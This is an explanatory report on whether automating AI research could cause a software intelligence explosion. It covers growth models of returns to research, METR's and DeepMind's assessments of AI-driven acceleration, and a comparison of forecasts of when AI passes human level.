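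Each time A doubles, effort must rise by a factor of 2^(1/r) to keep A growing at the same rate. That means 15% more effort if r is 5, twice as much if r is 1, and 32 times as much if r is 0.2. If effort grows at a steady exponential rate, A eventually grows at r times that rate. For example, if effort triples every year, A eventually triples every year if r is 1, and grows 1.7-fold a year if r is 0.5.

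The situation changes if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling software efficiency then lets the developer run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for R gives

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β).

Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, which means r is above 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the example of an AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two such AIs. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the second doubling takes six papers and three months, and the third takes 18 papers and four and a half months. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers, the second takes a month and a half and the third takes just over a month.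 Research gets harder in both cases, but in the second case the number of AIs grows faster than the number of papers needed for each doubling.

The next table gives results for three values of r, assuming that λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a month. Each later doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| Doubling of software efficiency | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
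| First | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 41 days | 30 days | 19 days |
| Third | 55 days | 30 days | 12 days |
| Fourth | 74 days | 30 days | 7.6 days |
| Fifth | 100 days | 30 days | 4.8 days |
| Total for five doublings | 10 months | 5 months | 74 days |
| Total for ten doublings | 4.5 years | 10 months | 81 days |

Even with r at 0.7, efficiency rises 32-fold in the first ten months, so progress can be fast even as it slows. With r at 3, efficiency in the model would become infinite after 82 days, which is impossible, so r cannot stay at 3 forever. A λ below 1 would make any speed-up or slowdown more gradual, but would not change which one happens. With λ at 0.5 and r at 3, each doubling would take 79% as long as the last instead of 63%.

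### Estimates of the returns to research

Forethought defines r as the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Researchers can estimate r from past data by comparing how fast efficiency grew with how fast the field's workforce grew. Forethought reports estimates that Epoch AI made this way.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
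| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 |
| Programs for satisfiability problems | 3.5 |

Forethought gives the most weight to the estimate for image recognition, and says a preliminary analysis put r at least as high for language models. It then adjusts the estimates upward. Faster ways of running models and improvements made after the main phase of training multiply the gains from better training, which might double r. New abilities that efficiency figures don't capture might double it again. Forethought's best guess is that r is about 1 to 4 while the supply of chips is growing, and 0.5 to 2 if the supply is fixed. The adjustments are judgments rather than measurements, and any one of them could change an estimate of 1.4 substantially, so the final range does not settle whether r is above 1.

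Software efficiency must also have a ceiling on any fixed set of chips, and r must fall to zero as efficiency approaches it. Forethought sees no reason for that ceiling to be just above human ability, because humans were merely the first species on Earth able to do science. In the model, if r stayed at 3 until efficiency had risen 32-fold and then dropped to zero, progress would stop after 74 days, but the developer would by then have the equivalent of 32 times as many AI researchers. If r fell gradually instead, progress would start to slow once r dropped below 1, before efficiency reached the ceiling.

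In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume that software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year, which puts r at 1. This result depends heavily on the estimate of software progress. If effort tripled every year, Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold annual software growth would put r at 2.1, and its interval of twofold to fiftyfold would put r between 0.6 and 3.6. The growth of effort is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by its coding agents rose 100-fold in six months. If total effort is now growing faster than threefold a year, all these estimates of r are too high for the present.

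### When AI does only part of the research

The threshold of 1 applies only when doubling software efficiency also doubles research effort. People still do much of the work, so the increase in effort is smaller. Cunningham and colleagues estimate this increase using the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling effective compute raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. Anthropic's staff reported that a model scoring about 16 points above the company's best model of early 2025 made them four times as productive, a gain of about 9% per point. On these figures, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by 48%.

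Progress would then sustain its own acceleration only if r were above about 1.8. If r were 1, each point on the index would have to add about 15% to research productivity instead of 9%. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably too weak now, although it is getting stronger. Epoch AI's tenfold estimate of software growth would reverse this conclusion, because it puts r at 2.1. But that estimate fits the index poorly. Tenfold software growth and fivefold compute growth together should add about 25 points a year, but leading models have gained about 14.

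The productivity figure is also weak, and probably too high. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, whose median estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4-fold to twofold, depending on the question. They reported a larger gain in speed, threefold, perhaps because AI helps people do things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. Counts of output may also overstate the gain. Anthropic's engineers were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but METR (2026) explains that this need not mean eight times as much research. If code is useful only in combination with other work, researchers may be writing it more than 23 times as fast and still be held up by the other work.

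### Experiments that need compute

A common objection to the model is that AI can add researchers but not the chips they need to test their ideas. Suppose a project takes five days of thinking and programming and five days of waiting for experiments. An AI that did the thinking and programming instantly would only halve the total time. Experiments take up most of a developer's research compute. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and other work, and 10% for final training runs.

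However, better software also means that experiments need less computing. If a developer can train a model of a given ability with half the computing, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. The number of experiments then grows as fast as the number of AI researchers, and the original model still works. This reply fails if experiments are informative only when they are almost as large as the leading models, because developers scale those up to use whatever computing they have.

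Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested both possibilities with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labour could readily replace compute. When they assumed that experiments had to grow with the size of leading models, labour could hardly replace compute. The historical data therefore cannot settle the dispute unless we also know how large experiments have to be.

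Forethought argues that small experiments can often be enough. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could also find bugs before an experiment starts, stop unpromising runs early, and focus on improvements that need little computing power, such as better prompts and tools. But past software progress happened while computing power was growing quickly, and researchers may have been making the easy discoveries at each new scale. With a fixed number of chips, there would be no new scale to explore, so r could be much lower than the historical figures suggest.

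Training time is another possible bottleneck, since a leading model can take months to train. Developers can use part of any efficiency gain to shorten training. After a 30-fold gain, for example, a developer could train a model in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute as before. Training time would therefore delay an acceleration more than prevent it, unless every useful improvement required long training runs.

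AI may also speed up some parts of research much more than others. Suppose half the cost of training comes from a process that AI can improve and half from one that it can't. Even if AI reduced the first half to nothing, total efficiency would only double, and the acceleration would then end. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) similarly compares an AI agent to a robot that helps people pick apples. If the robot reaches only the low branches, its rapid early progress is weak evidence of how it will do on the rest of the tree.

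AI systems doing AI research might find it hard to decide what counts as progress and to collect the right training data. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that AI research has many checkable measures, including how well a model predicts text it has not seen and how quickly it learns an unfamiliar video game. Patel also reports a study of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, in which better data accounted for more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the data improvement came from filtering and from machine-written text, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. That makes automating AI research more plausible, but Cunningham and colleagues suspect that developers can gain from filtering only once.

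Two of the Cunningham paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), say they do not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their own calculation suggests that the feedback is still below the threshold, so they disagree with the sceptics mainly about how safely one can extrapolate from the present.

### Evidence from inside two companies

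AI companies now use their own models heavily in research, so any strong feedback effect should begin to show in their rate of progress. METR studied this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Google DeepMind published its own assessment in October alongside a new model, Gemini 4 Argon. The table shows how the two assessments' methods differed.

| | Anthropic, assessed by METR | Google DeepMind, own assessment |
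|---|---|---|
| Measure of progress | Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, including unreleased models | An index of 92 tests |
| Recent period | Since October 2025 | Since April 2026 |
| Pace compared with earlier | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 1.3 times, not statistically significant |
| Evidence from staff | About 15 interviews, and internal surveys | A survey of 12 senior staff |
| Main explanation | AI's help with research | For Argon's high score, more investment and compute |

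METR's report, quoted by thezvi, concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, with much uncertainty. Most of AI's contribution came from assisting human researchers rather than working alone.

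METR also looked for limits on algorithms, training compute, experiments and data that would hold back progress over the next 12 months, and found no significant evidence of any. It is not confident in this finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Outsiders can't examine the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version of a roughly 100-page report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who says the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell exactly how much.

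The staff's own estimates were much higher. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered quickly in informal polls and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. If individuals really were 12 times as productive, the twofold gain in overall progress would be a sign of severe bottlenecks.

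Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on ixbt.com, gives the figures. The index rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April, compared with 0.091 before. AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed human work. The share of changes that staff delegated entirely to agents rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September.

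A real speed-up can fail to reach statistical significance, especially when measured over only six months. DeepMind's figures amount to a speed-up of about 30%, which is within the range METR considers plausible for Anthropic. The companies also use AI differently, so both assessments could be right. At the end of November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited the company's faster progress to advances in AI self-improvement, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. The pace may have changed after the October report, but Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement to show it.

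### Why a benchmark index does not settle r

METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration look larger than it is. But even a perfect index would measure the growth of capability, while r compares the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort.

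If compute grew fivefold a year throughout and software efficiency at first grew threefold a year, effective compute at first grew 15-fold a year. If index points rise with the logarithm of effective compute, then index points rising 1.9 times as fast would mean effective compute growing by a factor of 15^1.9, or about 170, each year. Compute accounts for a factor of five, so software efficiency would now be growing about 34-fold a year. Its logarithm would be rising 3.2 times as fast as before.

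With λ at 1, a sudden 3.2-fold increase in research effort would produce this acceleration whatever the returns to research, r, which affect only the growth that follows. If effort then stayed constant, the growth rate would fall by three-quarters once efficiency doubled with r at 0.5, but by only 29% with r at 2. Effort did not stay constant, however, because Anthropic's agents kept improving and its staff used them more. The table shows how fast effort would have to grow to maintain the 34-fold pace.

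| Returns to research | Required growth in effort per year |
|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | about 1,200-fold |
| r = 1 | 34-fold |
| r = 2 | about 6-fold |

A 1,200-fold increase in effort is hard to believe, so a full year at this pace would be some evidence against an r of 0.5. But at the lower end of METR's interval, software would be growing about 12-fold a year, and an r of 0.5 would require effort to grow about 135-fold. No one outside Anthropic knows whether the pace was steady all year, either. Distinguishing an r of 1 from an r of 2 requires data on algorithmic efficiency, staff and spending on agents. METR had access to all three, but outsiders do not have enough of the data to do the calculation.

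More productive researchers can also speed up progress without making the speed-up self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this difference with a number, similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic, that compares the strength of AI's feedback on research with the rate at which research becomes harder. The speed-up becomes self-sustaining when this number passes a threshold. Companies that learn from one another can cross the threshold together even if none of them would alone, so figures from a single company may miss part of the feedback.

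### Yudkowsky and Chollet against the evidence

Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that if AI did the research and each improvement made it a better researcher, progress would be faster than the history of chips suggests. Engineers' brains stayed the same while chips improved, so that history shows only what researchers of fixed ability can achieve. The growth model supports this, because the same r that gives steady progress with a steadily growing human workforce can give accelerating progress once AI does the work. For chips, r was about 5, far above the threshold for acceleration.

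Yudkowsky asked whether each gain leads to a larger or a smaller one. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a 1% gain in software efficiency raises research effort by about 0.56%. That increase leads to a further efficiency gain of 0.56% if r is 1, or about 1.2% if r is 2.1. The speed-up at Anthropic shows that the feedback Yudkowsky described is probably real and already large, but it doesn't show that each gain now leads to a larger one.

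Chollet's 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, offered science as a counterexample to such an explosion. Science improves its own tools and had gained exponentially more researchers, yet its progress looked roughly linear to Chollet. Bloom and colleagues found the same rise in research effort, but in chips the technology improved exponentially as effort rose. Rising effort is therefore good evidence that research gets harder, but not that r is below 1.

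Chollet also argued that inventions come from whole civilisations rather than single brains, so one clever machine could not do much better than its makers. This argument applies less to AI that a developer can copy. Forethought estimates that the computing power used to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. These copies would be more like a research community than a single brain, though they would share the same blind spots and might duplicate one another's work, which a low λ represents.

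The argument from bottlenecks has held up better. At DeepMind, most code changes still need people, and at Anthropic a reported twelvefold gain for individuals produced roughly a twofold gain for the company. Chollet expected new bottlenecks to keep appearing as old ones disappeared, while METR saw none that would stop progress within a year. DeepMind and Anthropic were both adding chips throughout, so neither has tested whether better software alone can keep progress accelerating.

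## Forecasting how far AI will pass human level

Forecasting capability in a field requires an estimate of how fast effective compute will grow, which depends partly on the returns to AI research. It also requires a scale of difficulty, a curve showing how much compute each level of difficulty takes, and some allowance for limits on performance and for points where the compute needed rises sharply. It is best to write down in advance which results would show the forecast to be wrong.

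### A worked forecast

The forecaster should fix the scale first, because the same progress can look like a slowdown on one scale and an acceleration on another. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares measuring capability to measuring heat. Each additional degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature, but no measure of AI capability has a unit like that. The forecaster can still choose a unit that means something to users and keep to it, such as a doubling of the 50% time horizon for programming.

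The next task is to estimate how much effective compute each step takes. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated that effective compute was growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, METR's doubling times of four to seven months mean that each doubling of the horizon takes two to four times the effective compute. The table uses a factor of 3 and starts from a horizon of 16 hours. In the second case, the factor starts at 3 but rises by 20% with each step.

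| Step | Time horizon | Month reached, constant factor | Month reached, rising factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 hours | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 64 hours | 11 | 12 |
| 3 | 128 hours | 17 | 20 |
| 4 | 256 hours | 23 | 29 |
| 5 | 512 hours | 29 | 38 |
| 6 | 1,024 hours | 34 | 49 |
| 7 | 2,048 hours | 40 | 60 |
| 12 | 65,536 hours | 69 | 131 |

After three years, the system has gained six steps with the constant factor and four with the rising one. After six years, it has gained 12 and seven. At 2,000 working hours a year, 12 steps bring it to tasks that take one person 33 years, and seven steps bring it to tasks that take one year.

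The two cases are only a month apart at the second step and three months apart at the third. They are even harder to tell apart when the forecaster does not know the starting factor. Fitting a constant factor to the first three steps of the rising case would give 3.6, which matches all three dates to within about a month. The fitted curve would then predict ten steps in six years, while the rising case reaches only seven. Measurement error makes the cases harder still to distinguish. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a span of 3.7 doublings. An interval that wide, centred on the constant case, would include the rising case for about three and a half years.

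Resources may not keep growing tenfold a year either. If spending on training stopped rising after three years, effective compute would then grow only about threefold a year, and the constant case would reach 9 steps in six years instead of 12. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the growth in spending cannot last much beyond 2030, when it would require trillions of dollars.

A forecaster can include ceilings and cliffs as further cases, each with its own probability. Suppose the forecaster gives the constant factor a 45% chance, the rising factor 35%, a cliff at which the sixth step costs 10,000 times as much as the fifth 10%, and a ceiling at step eight 10%. After six years, the constant factor leads to 12 steps, the rising factor to seven, the cliff to five and the ceiling to eight. The forecast is a 90% chance of at least seven steps and a 45% chance of 12. The average of about nine steps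 is less useful, because none of the four cases leads to it. The probabilities are judgments, but the forecaster can revise them after tests. For example, if success on one kind of problem rises sharply with a larger budget, a ceiling just above the present level becomes less likely.

Finally, the forecaster should say what would count against each case. The sixth step comes in month 34 if the factor is constant and in month 49 if it rises. If effective compute has grown as expected, a sixth step before month 38 would be evidence against a rising factor, and no sixth step by month 45 would be evidence against a constant one.

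Published forecasts have already failed in this way. *METR Time Horizons* forecast that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. It also suggested that if progress did not slow, AI would have a six-month horizon by early 2028 and could then roughly double the pace of research inside AI companies. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had already doubled by October 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecaster's similar miss. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time.

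### Measuring difficulty without people

The time a task takes people becomes a poor measure of its difficulty before AI passes the best people. METR already relies on estimates of that time for most of its longest tasks. Very long time horizons are also ambiguous, because a hundred people can finish 33 years of one person's work in a few months if the work divides well. An AI that can do such a project is therefore not necessarily exceeding human ability.

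The human baseline also changes as people use AI. METR let its testers use language models on some tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* instead assumed a typical AI researcher working without AI, and had a language model estimate how long that researcher would take. If AI tools halve the time people need for every task, the measured horizon of an unchanged AI halves too. A long-range forecast therefore needs a fixed baseline, such as people working without AI.

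Solve rates do not depend on human times, and neither does perplexity, a measure of how well a base model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity in November 2026 as a common measure for all developers. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi objects that it covers only pretraining and that scores are hard to compare because models divide text into tokens differently. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's chart, although reasoning training had greatly improved the models in between. Yudkowsky adds that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity. A forecaster could therefore predict a future model's perplexity exactly and still not know what the model could do.

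### Finding problems that AI can still fail

Most tests consist of problems that people have already solved. Beyond human level, forecasters have to use open problems, where a failure is hard to interpret. Suppose one model solves 300 of 1,000 open conjectures, and its successor, with ten times the effective compute, solves 330. The other 670 may be much harder, or many of them may be false or neither provable nor disprovable from the usual axioms. Asking for either a proof or a disproof makes the false conjectures solvable, but not those that the axioms can't settle.

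One remedy is to build problems from their solutions. A tester can multiply two large prime numbers in a moment and ask an AI to find them from the product. Such problems can be far too hard for any person, yet the tester knows each has an answer. If the successor model did much better on them but not on the conjectures, the conjectures would probably be the cause of the plateau. But skill at factoring may be a poor predictor of skill at proving theorems, so each field needs its own constructed problems.

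Some past discoveries can also serve as test problems. Patel suggests testing how quickly an AI that has seen only texts written before 1700 could work out general relativity. This is a demanding test of discovery, but it cannot measure how far an AI has surpassed people, because people already know the answer.

The check must also work without a human answer key. The fields below differ in how well they meet both conditions.

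| Field | Supply of new problems | Check beyond human level |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Unlimited, though many are trivial or unprovable | Lean |
| Board games | Larger boards and stronger opponents | The result of the game |
| Faster programs | Large, until programs near their minimum running time | Timing, plus proof that the program is correct |
| Training AI models | Large, while models keep improving | Scores on unseen text and unfamiliar games |
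| Drug development | Large | Trials that can take years |
| Election forecasting | A limited number of elections a year | The result, which is partly luck |
| Philosophy and management | Large | Mostly human judgment |

In the table's first four fields, developers can keep training and measuring AI after it passes human level. In the other fields, training and measurement are slower or less certain. A forecaster who is right 75% of the time needs about 600 questions to show reliably that their accuracy is above 70%. Philosophy has plenty of questions, but a judge who is worse at philosophy than the AI may reject its best answers.

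### From checkable work to judgment

METR's November 2026 update included tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America, in one task models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. AI therefore still trails people at some work that matters for research, even though it has solved mathematical problems that people could not.

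METR also found that models had improved at designing tests. It rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". The two findings are compatible if this bar is lower than the standard a design must meet for METR to use it. But two ratings a year apart are not enough to estimate a rate of progress, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

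A forecaster can model the gap in judgment as a delay or as slower growth. Suppose judgment is four steps behind programming. If both improve by about two steps a year, judgment reaches today's level of programming in two years. If judgment improves half as fast, that takes four years, and the gap grows by one step a year. METR's earlier results for operating a computer by sight looked like a delay, since horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. No comparable series exists for judgment.

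The evidence is mixed on whether gains from training on checkable tasks spread to other fields. Patel notes that developers first built reasoning models to solve school mathematics and simple programming problems, and that these models became useful in many other fields. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can train on automatic checks. A fourth measure, in which models had no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

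How much judgment matters depends on the goal. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) quotes Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful mathematical questions or find profound new fields. Patel replies that AI companies need this ability less than mathematicians do, because a company mainly wants a training method that works, whereas mathematicians want to understand. Patel also reports an AI researcher's view that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining known ideas. This makes searching through existing ideas look promising for AI research, but someone still has to choose which expensive experiments to run.

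### What extra capability is worth

An AI can become much more capable without achieving much more. In the newsletter Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith observes that AI has solved famous problems while employment and productivity have changed little. Regulations and other bottlenecks may be slowing the use of AI, or intelligence itself may have diminishing returns. Chollet suggested in March 2026 that raising intelligence is like making a ball rounder, so improvements eventually become too small to matter. Smith had made a similar suggestion a year earlier, giving the example of the mathematician Terence Tao, who is far better than most people at mathematics but probably not much better at choosing where to have lunch.

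The argument is strongest for tasks where performance is limited by missing information. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections, because much of the remaining error is chance. Forecasts of chaotic systems are limited in a similar way. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely extends the useful forecast by only about 20 days. A more intelligent forecaster can use the measurements better but cannot recover information they do not contain.

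Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the GPT-4 era, gives reasons to expect both large and small productivity gains from superintelligent AI. Skill compounds in complex projects. A poor planner may need twice as many steps and take twice as long over each, so the project takes four times as long. Similarly, a 10% advantage at each of ten stages multiplies to a 2.6-fold advantage. But a crane operator cannot work faster than the crane, and even a brilliant AI researcher must wait for experiments to finish. The essay left open whether superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive at AI research.

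A small advantage is worth most when people are competing for the same prize, as in Gwern's examples of patent races and long series of contests. This reply does not apply to every use of intelligence. For example, a restaurant recommendation that is 1% better is worth about 1% more, because it doesn't decide who wins a contest.

Smith also describes three ways AI could raise output without being much more intelligent than people. Companies can run more copies by building more data centres. AI can combine the small tricks that thousands of workers know but have never written down, such as those behind the mirrors Zeiss makes for chip factories. It may also find patterns too complicated for a person to understand, as it did with human language. A forecast of economic effects should therefore include the number of copies and their speed, which a difficulty scale leaves out.

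### Comparing the forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, published a forecast with one of the shortest timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

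Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From METR's estimates, they calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

They reached their dates in several ways.

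| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations with a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Straight line through recent gains in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in staff's reported productivity gains | Mid-2028 |

Research taste is skill at choosing promising ideas and experiments. The straight-line forecast is more cautious than the full model because it doesn't require AI to accelerate research any further. But it assumes that AI's judgment will keep improving at the recent rate, and AI was weakest at judgment in METR's own tests.

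The project's earlier forecasts show how much such assumptions matter. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. Among other changes, Kokotajlo shortened the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and the 80% horizon an AI would need from three years to one. If the horizon starts at one hour and doubles steadily, the wait is 69 months under the old assumptions and 44 under the new ones. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough, and they began using programmers' productivity as well.

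Patel's forecast relies on the similarity between AI research and mathematics. Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. As evidence, Patel cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. Patel expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as was made in the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. In the worked example, six years' growth in effective compute is enough for 12 steps if the compute needed per step rises by a constant factor, but only seven if the factor itself rises. Patel's conclusion therefore requires both a large speed-up in research and a factor that does not rise much.

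Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, doubts that an intelligence explosion is near. His doubt is reasonable if the feedback from AI research stays modest and the remaining work gets harder to automate. In the worked example, if the cost factor rises by 20% at each step, the twelfth step comes in 2037 instead of 2032.

thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, falls between these views, with a chance of somewhat under 50% for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and warns that small changes in acceleration can move the dates a great deal. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows the most extreme case, in which the acceleration compounds and a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

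Lifland and colleagues also ran their model with a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, followed by 1.7 in November. The extra speed, the part above 1, would then grow from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months. The next table extends this growth in three ways and shows how many steps one year of progress would add, assuming effective compute would grow tenfold in that year without the speed-up.

| Extra speed after November 2026 | Speed-up in November 2027 | Ordinary years of progress in one year | Steps, constant factor | Steps, rising factor |
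|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Gains 0.5 every six months | 2.7 | 2.2 | 4 | 3 |
| Multiplies by 3.5 every six months | 9.6 | 4.1 | 8 | 6 |

In a one-year forecast, the assumption about feedback matters more than the shape of the cost curve. The two measurements are consistent with all three continuations, and both are uncertain.

Several of the short forecasts also depend on the same report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. METR says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had more than one plausible interpretation. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much". Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain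 much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR, however, is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration. If Imas and Garicano are right, the feedback from AI is smaller than 1.7 implies, and the forecasts based on that figure predict dates that are too early.

A second assessment would help to settle how the speed-up is changing. By May 2027, it would be 1.7 if it stays constant, 2.2 if it grows linearly, and about 3.5 if it grows exponentially. METR's current error range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to distinguish the first two, but by November 2027 exponential growth would be unmistakable.
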